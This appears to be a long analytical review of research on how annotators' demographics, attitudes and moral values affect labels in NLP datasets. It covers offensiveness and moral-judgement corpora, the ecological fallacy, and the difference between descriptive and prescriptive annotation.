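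Forbes and colleagues report different results for this answer in their text and their table. In the text, they write that workers who were women, highly educated or younger chose more favourable social judgements, but in the table, gender and age are not significant. The text also links income and social class to slightly higher estimates of agreement with a rule, whereas the table shows no significant effect of class and a negative coefficient for income. Perhaps the text describes an earlier version of the analysis. The table seems more reliable because it gives the coefficients and the method used to correct for multiple testing.

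The table has no row for race, and the pool had too few Black workers for a useful estimate anyway. The significance tests also have a problem. Forbes and colleagues describe controls for rules and actions, but not a random intercept for each worker, which is a regression term that gives each annotator a separate baseline. Without it, the regression treats 20,000 answers from at most 137 people as if each came from a different person. The answers of a few women who habitually give high estimates could then look like strong evidence about women in general.

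Someone who holds the view can reasonably reply to these modest numbers that the regression compares people's answers to existing rules, but the pool also wrote those rules. A worker who reads about a wedding quarrel decides whether it is about friendship, money or respect for parents, and that choice determines which judgements enter the dataset. The regression could not detect any effect of background on which rules people think of.

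### Offensiveness ratings from a sample matched to the population

Some evidence on social-bias labels comes from much broader pools. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 1,484 annotators through Prolific, in samples matched to the US population on sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, has 45,000 annotations from four tasks: rating the offensiveness of Reddit comments, rating the politeness of emails, rewriting emails to sound more polite, and answering questions about a passage.

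For the offensiveness task, 262 people each rated 50 comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Pei and Jurgens chose mostly borderline comments because they expected background to matter most for those, so the differences between groups may be larger than in an ordinary stream of posts.

Black participants rated the same comment about 0.29 points higher than white participants did, and Hispanic participants rated it about 0.30 points lower than white participants did. Adding Black participants to a mostly white pool would thus raise its average rating and adding Hispanic participants would lower it, so we can't predict which way the labels would move just from knowing that a pool is more diverse. The estimate for Hispanic participants is the least precise of the racial coefficients, which suggests that it rests on few people. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points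 higher than the youngest group did. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between levels of education, but non-binary participants gave lower ratings.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the scores that earlier annotators had given the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for white participants and only about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants, from which they infer that the earlier annotators were probably white. This inference is weaker than it looks. Each comment received about nine ratings. In a sample matched to the population, six or more of them would typically come from white participants and only one or two, if any, from Black participants, and an average of one or two ratings is much noisier than an average of six. If a single rating has reliability $\rho$, noise multiplies the correlation between a $k$-person average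 and any outside score by

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}.$$

The agreement among participants, 0.29, is a rough value for $\rho$. If six raters reach a correlation of 0.66, one rater with the same outlook would reach about 0.42, and two about 0.53. Group size could therefore explain most of the gap.

The differences in average ratings are better evidence, since a small group makes an average less certain but doesn't bias it. But the regression has the same weakness as the Social Chemistry analysis, because it includes a random intercept for each comment but none for each participant. Other researchers have since re-analysed its data.

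The questions in the reading task have right answers, but accuracy also varied with race, age and education. Pei and Jurgens note that the gaps resemble known inequalities in schooling and economic opportunity. Since groups can differ on a task where values play almost no part, a difference in offensiveness ratings does not necessarily reflect a difference in values. Pei and Jurgens suggest, for example, that older participants may be less used to the way people write on Reddit.

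### What annotators believe and who they are

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tried to separate the two. They recorded annotators' race, gender and politics along with seven attitudes, including empathy, attachment to tradition, belief in unrestricted speech and racist beliefs. They measured racist beliefs with items from the Modern Racism Scale, which covers resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

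In the first of two studies, 641 Mechanical Turk workers each rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were anti-Black ("I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"), five were in African American English and five contained swearing, with no overlap between the types. A survey beforehand helped the researchers recruit a politically and racially mixed group, although 85% were still white and 59% liberal. These are the main results for the anti-Black posts:

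| Annotator trait | Measure | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Belief in unrestricted speech | r | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | r | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Politics (positive: conservatives higher) | r | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Gender (positive: women higher) | d | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Race (positive: Black annotators higher) | d | 0.30 | Not significant |

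The last two rows use Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations, which can't be compared directly with a correlation. In a sample with this racial mix, a d of 0.30 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10. Politics therefore predicts how offensive someone finds these posts much better than race does, and racist beliefs predict it better still. On average, Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators rated them 3.59, so both groups found them offensive.

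There are two reasons to discount the correlation of −0.57 somewhat. One of the five posts argues that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and a person who agrees with scale items that play down racial inequality is unlikely to rate that post as racist, so the scale and the ratings partly measure the same thing. The workers also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, and may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings. Neither reason accounts for the result for politics, though, and a researcher choosing annotators would still want to know about both traits.

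The links were much weaker for the other two kinds of post. Workers with stronger racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist (r = 0.09). Black and white workers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found those posts, which surprised Sap and colleagues. Swearing offended traditionalists (r = 0.25) and conservatives (r = 0.17) more than other people. A pool with more conservatives would therefore give lower ratings to anti-Black posts and higher ratings to swearing, so its make-up would change which posts count as toxic as well as how many.

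The second study is closer to how researchers build real datasets. It had 571 posts and 173 workers, and six people rated each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers. Sap and colleagues used a regression with a random intercept for each worker, so that they didn't treat repeated answers from the same person as independent. For anti-Black posts, the significant or nearly significant predictors of racism ratings were all attitudes: racist beliefs (−0.185), belief that hate speech does harm (0.154) and belief in unrestricted speech (−0.138). Politics, gender and race were not among them. Politics did matter for posts in African American English, which conservatives rated as more offensive (0.143) and more racist (0.206). With 173 workers, the study could easily have missed modest effects, but it gives little support to the idea that race alone shapes these labels.

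Workers' attitudes also affect how they label misogyny. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 workers label tweets aimed at women in public life. Politics, personality, moral integrity and sexist attitudes all affected how often workers agreed with the experts' labels and how many tweets they tagged as hate speech. The researchers acknowledge that the experts' labels are not the truth, so "accuracy" here means agreement with a small team that had its own view of what counts as misogyny.

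### Raters who belong to the group under attack

People may notice something in an insult aimed at their own group that others miss. Goyal and others tested this in 2022 with news-site comments from the Civil Comments dataset, many of which mention Black or LGBTQ people. They had three pools of US raters rate the same comments for toxicity: one pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and one as neither. Rater identity had a statistically significant effect on the ratings of comments about these groups. Goyal and others argue that raters who share an identity with a comment's subject give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen raters.

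This design suits the question better than a general population sample, because each minority group has a full pool of raters instead of one or two per comment. The result also fits the higher offensiveness ratings that Black annotators gave to anti-Black posts. But belonging to the target group doesn't always matter. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Wojatzki and others in which 40 women and 40 men judged 400 German statements about women. The two groups' judgments were consistent, particularly on the most extreme statements. And in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black workers rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than white workers did, but their racism ratings were not significantly higher.

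### What holders of the view want from recruitment

Most people who hold some version of this view are researchers in natural language processing, and several build datasets themselves. Sap and Yejin Choi, for instance, co-wrote both Social Chemistry 101 and *Annotators with Attitudes*. Supporters of the view agree that dataset makers should find out and report who their annotators are. According to a 2020 review that Pei and Jurgens cite, only 12 of 63 datasets of offensive language came with detailed information about annotators.

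Pei and Jurgens favour a demographically balanced pool, while Goyal and others favour pools drawn from the groups that the texts concern. These recommendations can conflict. About 12% of Americans are Black, so if three people drawn at random from a pool matched to the population judged each post, Black annotators would form a majority on only about 4% of posts, including among posts that insult Black people. Giving them a majority on those posts would require a pool with a larger share of Black annotators than the population has.

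Sap and colleagues add attitudes to the recruitment criteria. For posts in African American English, they suggest including annotators who speak the dialect or understand that it isn't inherently toxic. For posts that contain swearing, they suggest including both traditional and less traditional annotators. They also recommend attaching short attitude scores to a dataset and modelling the spread of answers instead of taking a majority vote. Their evidence supports recruiting by attitude more than recruiting by race or age, since attitudes were the better predictors in both of their studies.

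Recruiting by attitude also forces researchers to decide openly whose attitudes should count. Sap and colleagues list several hate-speech datasets whose makers selected workers for their liberal ideology, including the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which Sap had led. If that is right, the three-to-one majority of liberals in that corpus's pool was partly a choice, not just a result of who works on Mechanical Turk. Workers with racist beliefs rate anti-Black posts as less racist, so a team that wants to catch such posts has reason to avoid those workers. But selecting for liberal ideology also removes many people who differ from the team on swearing or loyalty, where it is much less clear that anyone is mistaken. Hettiachchi and colleagues discuss tools that let researchers specify a balanced or skewed pool, and similarly point out that the right mix is seldom obvious and that the researchers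 who set it have their own biases.

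## The view that group averages do not describe individuals

Conservatives may well care more about loyalty than liberals do on average, and Black annotators may on average find anti-Black posts more offensive than white annotators do. But people in the same group differ so much that these averages are a poor guide to any particular annotator. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) make this argument about offensiveness ratings in *D3CODE*. They warn that efforts to diversify annotator pools can reduce annotators' differences to demographics, even though people within any demographic group hold varied values. Fraser and colleagues give a similar caution about their own demographic explanation of Delphi.

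The mistake these researchers have in mind is called the ecological fallacy because sociologists used "ecological" for statistics about areas, such as neighbourhoods or states.

### Robinson's literacy figures

The best-known demonstration is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which the sociologist W. S. Robinson published in 1950. Sociologists at the time often had figures for areas but not for the people in them, so they correlated the area figures and drew conclusions about people. Robinson used the 1930 US census to calculate correlations across areas and across individuals for everyone aged ten or over.

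| Correlation of illiteracy with | Among individuals | Among 48 states | Among nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

A division's share of Black residents predicted its illiteracy rate almost perfectly, but race only weakly predicted whether an individual was illiterate. About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate, so most people in both groups could read. White people made up 61% of those who couldn't.

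For immigrants, even the direction of the relationship differed between individuals and states. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the US, but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, which could wrongly suggest that immigrants were more literate. The state figures showed this pattern because immigrants had tended to settle where the native-born population was unusually literate.

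The psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed the problem before Robinson, in 1939, according to an article by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer that Gelman (2011) quotes in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*. The article credits the name "ecological fallacy" to a 1958 paper by Hanan Selvin.

Later researchers corrected Robinson on two points. The smaller correction was to his data. In 2011, te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that he had used the wrong state figures and that the correlation of −0.526 should have been about −0.46. This doesn't affect his argument.

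The larger correction is that Robinson left out the effect of where people lived. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the same census with a model that included both individuals and states. The racial and immigrant make-up of the states could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between them. States with Jim Crow laws segregating their schools had more illiteracy, and the effect was strongest for Black residents. Once the model allowed for differences between states, the link between race and illiteracy among individuals became considerably weaker, so part of that link reflected where people lived. Subramanian and colleagues call the neglect of such surroundings the "individualistic fallacy". They accept Robinson's basic point, and according to Harvard Medical School's account of the work, they did not dispute his calculations.

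Robinson also overreached when he called ecological correlations "meaningless". They are meaningless as substitutes for individual correlations, but some questions are about groups. The average label in a dataset is a fact about the pool of annotators, so using group averages to predict it is not a fallacy, provided that the annotators resemble the groups they come from. The ecological fallacy is a much stronger objection to explaining a particular annotator's answer by that annotator's group than to the view that a pool's make-up affects its labels overall.

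### Variance between groups and within them

The statistics behind this are simple. Let $Y$ be a person's answer and $G$ the person's group. The law of total variance splits the spread of all the answers into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid G]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid G)\big].$$

The total variance in ratings is the variance between the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Suppose three people in one group rate a comment 2, 3 and 4, and three people in another rate it 3, 4 and 5. The group averages are 3 and 4, so the variance between them is 0.25. The variance within each group is 0.67, so the total is 0.92. Replacing each person's rating with the group average removes the 0.67, which is nearly three quarters of the variance.

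This is also why averaging usually inflates correlations. A correlation is weak when many people depart from the general pattern, and averaging hides those people. Robinson gives an exact relation, which can be rearranged as

$$r = \eta_X\,\eta_Y\,r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among all individuals, $r_e$ is the correlation among group averages, and $r_w$ is the average correlation among people within the same group. The quantities $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ are the shares of variance in $X$ and $Y$ that lie between groups. If groups account for 4% of the variance in each variable, $\eta_X = \eta_Y = 0.2$. If the variables are also uncorrelated within groups ($r_w = 0$), a correlation of 1 among the averages corresponds to a correlation of only 0.04 among individuals.

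Two variables can be strongly correlated across group averages but almost uncorrelated across individuals if the relation within each group has the opposite direction. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a commentary on causal claims in epidemiology, gives an invented example with 16 people in four groups. In each group, people with higher values of one variable tend to have lower values of the other. The two variables correlate at 0.998 across the group averages and at −0.072 across the individuals.

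Most psychological research on politics and moral foundations doesn't have this problem, because Graham and colleagues correlated individuals' answers with their own politics. The inflation arises when someone compares the average scores of countries, states or parties and treats a neat pattern as evidence of how alike their members are. Robinson's figures show that broader groupings make this worse. The correlation between race and illiteracy rose from 0.773 to 0.946 when he merged 48 states into nine divisions.

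### What a difference of 0.30 looks like

Suppose two groups of equal size rate a post for offensiveness. The ratings in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread, and the averages differ by $d = 0.30$ standard deviations. Sap and colleagues found a gap of this size between Black and white annotators rating anti-Black posts.

The two curves overlap by

$$2\,\Phi(-d/2) = 2\,\Phi(-0.15) \approx 0.88,$$

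where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve below $z$. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person from the higher group gives the higher rating with probability

$$\Phi(d/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(0.212) \approx 0.58.$$

Suppose two equal-sized groups rate a post, their average ratings differ by 0.3, and ratings within each group are normally distributed with a variance of 1. A random member of the higher group would rate the post above a random member of the lower group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups had the same average. About 38% of the lower group would rate the post above the higher group's average. Each group's average is 0.15 from the overall one, so the variance between groups is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, compared with 1 within them. Group membership therefore accounts for about 2% of the variance.

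Yet the same gap can matter a lot when many labels are added up, because averaging tends to cancel out individual differences but not a shared one. In samples of ten people from each group, the group with the higher overall average also has the higher sample average about 75% of the time. With 100 people from each, this rises to about 98%.

The labels can also shift noticeably. If a post counts as offensive when its rating falls above the midpoint between the two group averages, about 56% of the higher group's answers would be "offensive", compared with 44% of the lower group's. In a dataset with 100,000 single-answer labels, using only annotators from the higher group would produce about 12,000 more "offensive" labels than using only annotators from the lower group. Changing the pool's make-up by ten percentage points would change the number of "offensive" labels by about 1,200. The gap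 is proportionally larger for extreme answers. If the cut-off were two standard deviations above the midpoint, the higher group would pass it about twice as often (3.2% of answers compared with 1.6%).

Individual differences cancel out only when an average includes many people. Collecting many labels from the same few people, such as the ten or so Black workers who worked on Social Chemistry, is not enough.

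### From a group to a person

The 58% figure is the simplest argument against inferring a person's answer from a group average, but it depends on ratings following a normal curve. Ratings on a five-point scale often cluster at one end. When they do, a random member of the group with the higher average may not even be more likely than a random member of the other group to give the higher rating.

Suppose that in group A, 80% of people rate a joke 2 out of 5 for offensiveness and the other 20%, who find it deeply insulting, rate it 5. In group B, half rate it 2 and half rate it 3. Group A has the higher average, 2.6 compared with 2.5. But if we draw one person at random from each group, the person from A gives the higher rating 20% of the time, the lower rating 40% of the time, and the same rating 40% of the time. Group A finds the joke more offensive on average, even though most of its members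 rate it no higher than anyone in group B does.

Researchers can avoid using a group's average to describe its members by reporting the whole distribution of the group's answers. The distribution also matters for moderation, since a joke that deeply insults one person in five probably calls for a different decision from one that mildly bothers everybody.

### From a state to a person

Forbes and colleagues scored each Social Chemistry worker's politics by the voting record of the worker's state, which is much like the inference from area to individual that Robinson warned against. They label this score simply as politics in their results table, although they describe it in the text as inferred from where the worker lived.

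California has backed Democrats for decades and Texas has backed Republicans, so the two states fall at opposite ends of such a scale. Yet in 2016, among people who voted for one of the two main candidates, about 66% of Californians and 45% of Texans chose Hillary Clinton. In a sample with equal numbers of these voters from each state, the correlation between state and individual vote would be only about 0.2. Including states in the middle of the scale would probably not make the score a much better guide to how an individual votes.

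A weak proxy makes an effect look smaller than it is. Forbes and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.075 between the state score and workers' estimates of how many people would agree with a judgement. If the score mattered only because it reflected the workers' own politics, and its correlation with those politics was 0.2, the effect of their politics would be about $0.075 / 0.2 \approx 0.37$. That is more than three times the largest coefficient in the analysis, 0.104 for gender, so the state score's small coefficient doesn't show that politics has little effect.

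An effect of 0.37 seems too large to be likely, though, and workers' surroundings may explain it instead. Workers were estimating what other people think, and someone surrounded by Democrats may give a different estimate from someone surrounded by Republicans, whatever their own politics. The answers about cultural pressure, which only the state score predicted, fit this explanation even better, because the instructions mentioned family, friends, community and society at large as possible sources of pressure. Chance differences among at most 137 workers could also have produced these results, but the score is a reasonable measure of people's surroundings. Subramanian and colleagues would presumably want it in the model for that reason, alongside a separate question about each worker's own politics.

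### From a population group to its crowd workers

Even an accurate average for a group in the population may not hold for the members of that group who do crowd work. Conservatives who label Reddit posts for a few cents each may be younger and more used to coarse language than conservatives in general. Matching a pool to the census corrects the size of each group but doesn't make the people recruited from it typical of that group.

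Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner tested this for politics in *Are Samples Drawn from Mechanical Turk Valid for Research on Political Ideology?* (2015). They compared a large sample of Mechanical Turk workers with two national samples, one surveyed online and one face to face. In all three samples, liberals and conservatives differed in much the same personality traits and values. This supports applying psychologists' findings about the public to annotators. However, liberals on Mechanical Turk held more characteristically liberal values and attitudes than liberals in the national samples.

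The direction of a political difference therefore seems to carry over from the public to the platform better than its size does. A pool that is 63% liberal, like that of the Social Bias Inference Corpus, may lean further left than the percentage suggests. The 2016 study by Levay and others is more reassuring, because many of the differences it found between Mechanical Turk workers and respondents to a national survey shrank once the researchers adjusted for a few easily measured traits. The workers therefore did not seem to be unusual in some hidden way. Neither study asked people to judge short texts or to pass the quizzes and trial rounds that annotators often face.

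The problem is worse in international pools. Davani and colleagues recruited annotators in 21 countries through an online survey panel and required them to read and write English well. They chose this design because companies often have English text labelled by people around the world. But an Egyptian who meets that requirement is probably more educated, and more familiar with American arguments, than most Egyptians. Davani and colleagues accept that their sample may not represent each region's population well. Their regional averages describe English-speaking panel members, and the differences between the regions' populations could be larger.

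### Moral variety across regions

D3CODE is still one of the best sources on variation within groups, because it recorded people's moral values as well as their demographics. Its 4,309 participants came from eight regions, with over 500 people in each. Each rated 40 items, mostly social media comments, for offensiveness on a five-point scale, then completed the revised moral foundations questionnaire, which gives six scores.

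Davani and colleagues sorted the participants into six clusters by their moral scores, without using where they lived. Most people in the cluster that agreed most strongly with every foundation came from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab world. Most people in the cluster that agreed least came from western Europe, Oceania and the Chinese cultural sphere. But no cluster matched a region. A participant's region made some moral profiles more likely but did not determine which one the participant had.

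The two extreme clusters may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires. In some cultures people are more likely to agree with any statement they are shown, and a person who agrees with everything will look strongly committed to all six foundations. The clusters with high scores on some foundations and low scores on others are better evidence of moral variety.

The researchers then tested whether people in the same group gave similar offensiveness ratings. They divided agreement within each group by agreement between its members and everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means members agreed more with each other than with outsiders.

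| Grouping | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Average of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight regions | 1.00 (Chinese cultural sphere) | 1.36 (sub-Saharan Africa) | 1.18 |
| Six moral clusters | 0.75 (lowest agreement with the foundations) | 1.46 (little concern with purity, moderate on the rest) | 1.05 |

These results support only part of the case against group averages. The most cohesive group was a moral cluster, but regions were more cohesive than moral clusters on the whole. Members of the cluster with the lowest moral scores agreed less with one another than with outsiders, so people who endorse the questionnaire's statements only weakly evidently don't share a view of what is offensive.

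The low agreement everywhere is better support for the view. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, agreement among North Americans was 0.14, and their agreement with everybody else was 0.11. North Americans agreed slightly more with each other than with people elsewhere, but their agreement was still low. Davani and colleagues chose half the comments from those likely to divide people, so agreement on everyday comments would probably be higher.

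### Moral profiles in a small European pool

Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, looked for a link between demographics and moral values among their annotators. Their corpus contains 2,094 YouTube comments about six celebrities who had faced public calls for a boycott or some other form of "cancelling", including J.K. Rowling, Kanye West and Ellen DeGeneres. The 57 annotators were 30 students, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 AI researchers. They watched a short news report on each case, then marked whether each comment attacked or defended the celebrity and rated how unacceptable it was from 1 to 4. They also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

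None of the annotators' moral scores was significantly related to gender, age or which of the three kinds of participant they were. This is limited evidence against a relationship, because with 57 people a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, and the average correlation between age and moral foundations in a large meta-analysis was only 0.06. All but three of the annotators belonged to the two youngest adult generations, so there was little variation in age. Most were white Italians. The published list of their traits does not include politics, the trait most closely tied to moral foundations in earlier research.

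Lo and colleagues also sorted the annotators into two moral clusters. The 16 people in the smaller cluster put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity than the 41 in the larger one. Over all six celebrities, both clusters gave comments the same average unacceptability, 2.03, because their differences on individual celebrities cancelled out. The smaller cluster was harsher about comments on DeGeneres (2.27 compared with 2.05) and more lenient about those on the singer Lizzo (2.59 compared with 2.72).

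A researcher who compared only the overall averages would have wrongly concluded that moral outlook made no difference. But Lo and colleagues overstate the role of morality when they say it drove disagreement more than gender did. The average gap per celebrity, ignoring direction, was about 0.12 points both between the moral clusters and between women and men. Women gave higher ratings to five of the six celebrities, so the gender gap remains in the overall average (2.07 compared with 1.96), while the moral gaps cancel out. In this pool, moral outlook was largely separate from gender and about equally important.

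### Disagreement within communities

Members of a community may also disagree about insults aimed at it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied an anti-Black slur, an anti-gay slur and a slur for women, each of which some of its targets have reclaimed as a term of pride or affection. They recruited 21 annotators from the targeted communities. For each slur, six to nine of them judged 100 posts, marking whether the slur was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech.

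The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Averaged over the questions, alpha was 0.21 for the slur for women, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the anti-Black slur. Annotators agreed most on whether a use was derogatory, but the highest score on that question was only 0.33. Chance and colleagues conclude that membership of a community is not enough to establish a reliable gold label.

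In one case, two annotators disagreed about a tweet that joked about women wanting "a lemonade moment". One took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album was called *Lemonade*, and the other thought the tweet was nonsense. They chose opposite labels for how the slur in the tweet was being used. They may have had the same values and differed only in what they recognised.

Several features of the study could have lowered agreement regardless of what the annotators thought about reclaimed slurs. They saw the posts without the author's profile or the surrounding conversation, received no training, and found some of the categories hard to tell apart. Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because the level of agreement expected by chance is then very high. Alpha was −0.06 on whether to report posts with the anti-Black slur if the author were not Black, but the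 annotators may still have mostly agreed. Most importantly, nobody outside the communities labelled the same posts, so the study can't show whether insiders agree with each other more than outsiders do.

Chance and colleagues recruited through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and do not claim that their results generalise. In one way, the narrow recruitment makes the disagreement more striking, since one might expect people with such similar jobs and training to agree more than their communities do as a whole.

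These results are compatible with the finding by Goyal and others that Black and LGBTQ raters, on average, judge comments about their own groups differently from other raters. A group's average can differ from everyone else's even when its members disagree with one another. When they do disagree, recruiting several people from the targeted group is more useful than recruiting one, because one member's judgment does not reliably predict the others'.

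Annotators in the same group disagree partly because their values differ in lasting ways, but also because they read ambiguous texts differently and don't always give the same answer twice. D3CODE and the cancelling corpus provide more direct evidence of differences in values, because they measured people's values separately from their labels.

### Group membership as a starting guess

The natural reply is that a group average still gives some evidence about an individual, even if it is weak. Before an annotator has answered anything, the best available estimate of their answer is the average for people like them, and ignoring a known difference between groups would make that estimate worse. Statisticians call this starting estimate a prior. Using one is not a fallacy, as long as the user remembers how uncertain it is and replaces it when better information is available.

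When the gap between two groups of equal size is 0.30, knowing a person's group helps very little in predicting that person's rating. Someone guessing whether the rating is above or below the overall average will be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing the group. Knowing the group reduces the typical error in guessing the rating itself by about 1%.

Other clues are worth more. If a trait and a rating both follow normal curves and correlate at $r$, knowing whether a person is above or below the median on the trait gives the right guess about the rating with probability

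$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin |r|}{\pi}.$$

In Sap and colleagues' first study, annotators' offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts correlated with their politics at −0.37 and with their racist beliefs at −0.51. With correlations of this size, guessing whether an annotator's ratings were above or below the median would be right about 62% of the time from politics and 67% from racist beliefs. The overlap between the racism scale and the posts probably inflates the second figure.

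The prior also loses its value quickly once a person starts answering. Suppose that any two answers to similar items from the same person correlate at $\rho$ within that person's group. After $k$ answers, the best estimate of the person's usual answer combines their own average with the group's, and the group average gets a weight of

$$\frac{1-\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, the weight on the group average is 0.70 after one answer, 0.19 after ten and less than 0.05 after 50. The average Social Chemistry worker completed about 2,700 breakdowns. To someone who had all of them, the worker's race or age would add almost nothing to an estimate of the worker's habits.

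A prior can also come from the wrong population, as when someone uses mostly white samples to estimate how much a Black liberal cares about purity. Adding more traits to the estimate helps only if researchers have studied enough people who share them all, and averages for narrow combinations are usually based on few people.

Group membership is therefore most useful during recruitment, when there are no labels yet and a researcher wants to avoid a pool that leans one way. If an older dataset came with only demographic percentages, they are still worth using to judge which way the labels as a whole might lean, but not to explain why a particular worker called something wrong.

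## The view that many labels do not record the annotator's own values

People who hold a third view want to check first whether a label shows what its annotator thinks is right or offensive. Those who argue about pools and group averages mostly assume that it does. If annotators were asked for something else, or had no settled opinion, a gap between groups may have little to do with their values, and recruiting a more representative pool may not help.

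### Four questions in one dataset

Social Chemistry is a good test case because its workers answered several kinds of question about the same rule. Forbes and colleagues worded four of the questions roughly as follows.

| Label | What the worker answered | What a gap between groups could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgement | Which option best matches the judgement already in the rule? | Different readings of a word such as "tacky" |
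| Agreement | What portion of people probably agree? | Different beliefs about other people |
| Legality | How legal is this where you live? | Different local laws, or different knowledge of them |
| Cultural pressure | How much pressure do you, or those you know, feel about this? | Different families, friends and communities |

None of these questions asks whether the worker thinks the action is wrong. Suppose a man and a woman both disapprove of uninviting a wedding guest, but she expects 90% of people to agree and he expects 60%. Their answers would add to the gender gap in the agreement estimates, the largest demographic effect in the dataset, even though they have the same moral opinion.

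Forbes and colleagues wanted the dataset to include controversial opinions and mark them as controversial. They used the agreement estimate to mark them, but workers also have to use it to record their own disagreement. A worker who rejects a rule that nearly everyone else accepts can't record both facts. A low estimate could mean that the worker disagrees with the rule or that the worker thinks most people would disagree with it.

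Even the people who wrote the rules may not have been stating their own values. Forbes and colleagues define a rule of thumb as a "descriptive cultural norm" and told writers to describe cultural expectations. Someone who wrote that withdrawing an invitation is tacky may have been reporting etiquette that they don't care about. The writer's background would still matter, but more because people know their own community's customs best than because of what the writer believes.

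### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the terms researchers now use for this problem. In descriptive annotation, researchers want each annotator's own view, and the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write one view into their guidelines and want annotators to apply it, whether or not they agree with it. A social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy would choose the prescriptive approach.

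They tested the difference with 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK, who labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They assigned the workers at random to three groups of 20:

- One group answered whether they personally felt the post was hateful.
- One group answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, and had detailed guidelines to consult.
- One group answered the same question about criteria, but had only a one-sentence definition.

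Pairs of workers agreed 74% of the time when they gave their own view and 94% of the time when they were given detailed guidelines. If disagreement were spread evenly over the tweets, about three of 20 workers would dissent on each tweet in the first case and fewer than one in the second. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Krippendorff's alpha does, rose from 0.20 to 0.78. Röttger and colleagues chose tweets on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so workers would probably disagree less about ordinary tweets.

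The workers given only a definition agreed with each other no more than those giving their own view (73%, with a kappa of 0.15), and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets divided them. Without detailed rules, workers asked for an objective judgement seem to have fallen back on their own opinions.

A descriptive dataset needs a defined population and a sample that represents it, and Röttger and colleagues think this takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. If half the population would call a post hateful, the share among three randomly chosen annotators has a standard error of 29 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 annotators. By this standard, a dataset with one to three annotators per item can't show what the public thinks about a given item, even if the annotator pool as a whole matches the census.

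Ideal prescriptive guidelines would lead every annotator to the same labels, so the labels would depend heavily on who wrote the guidelines and not on the annotators' demographics. Röttger and colleagues warn that the writers may disregard minority beliefs if nobody from marginalised groups takes part, though readers can at least inspect written guidelines and object to them.

Many datasets fall between the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. Röttger and colleagues sorted 11 datasets of abusive language and found that only five closely followed one approach (three descriptive, two prescriptive). Four leaned moderately towards one, and two had no clear alignment. Social Chemistry is also hard to classify. Workers transcribed a judgement, which is a prescriptive task, but the judgement came from another worker's idea of what society expects, not from a written policy.

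### Answers without a settled opinion

Even a worker who is asked for a personal view may not have one. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's answers. It draws on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently answered without having a stable opinion.

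Ghafouri and colleagues rank answers by how much they reveal about a person's values. Non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no opinion, rank lowest, and the researchers would discard them or give them less weight. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, rank next. They carry some information but can change with the wording. Genuine preferences rank highest. They are stable over time and across wordings, and they fit with the person's related views. The researchers treat answers from people who misread or misunderstood the task as a separate problem, which they would fix by changing the task or screening annotators.

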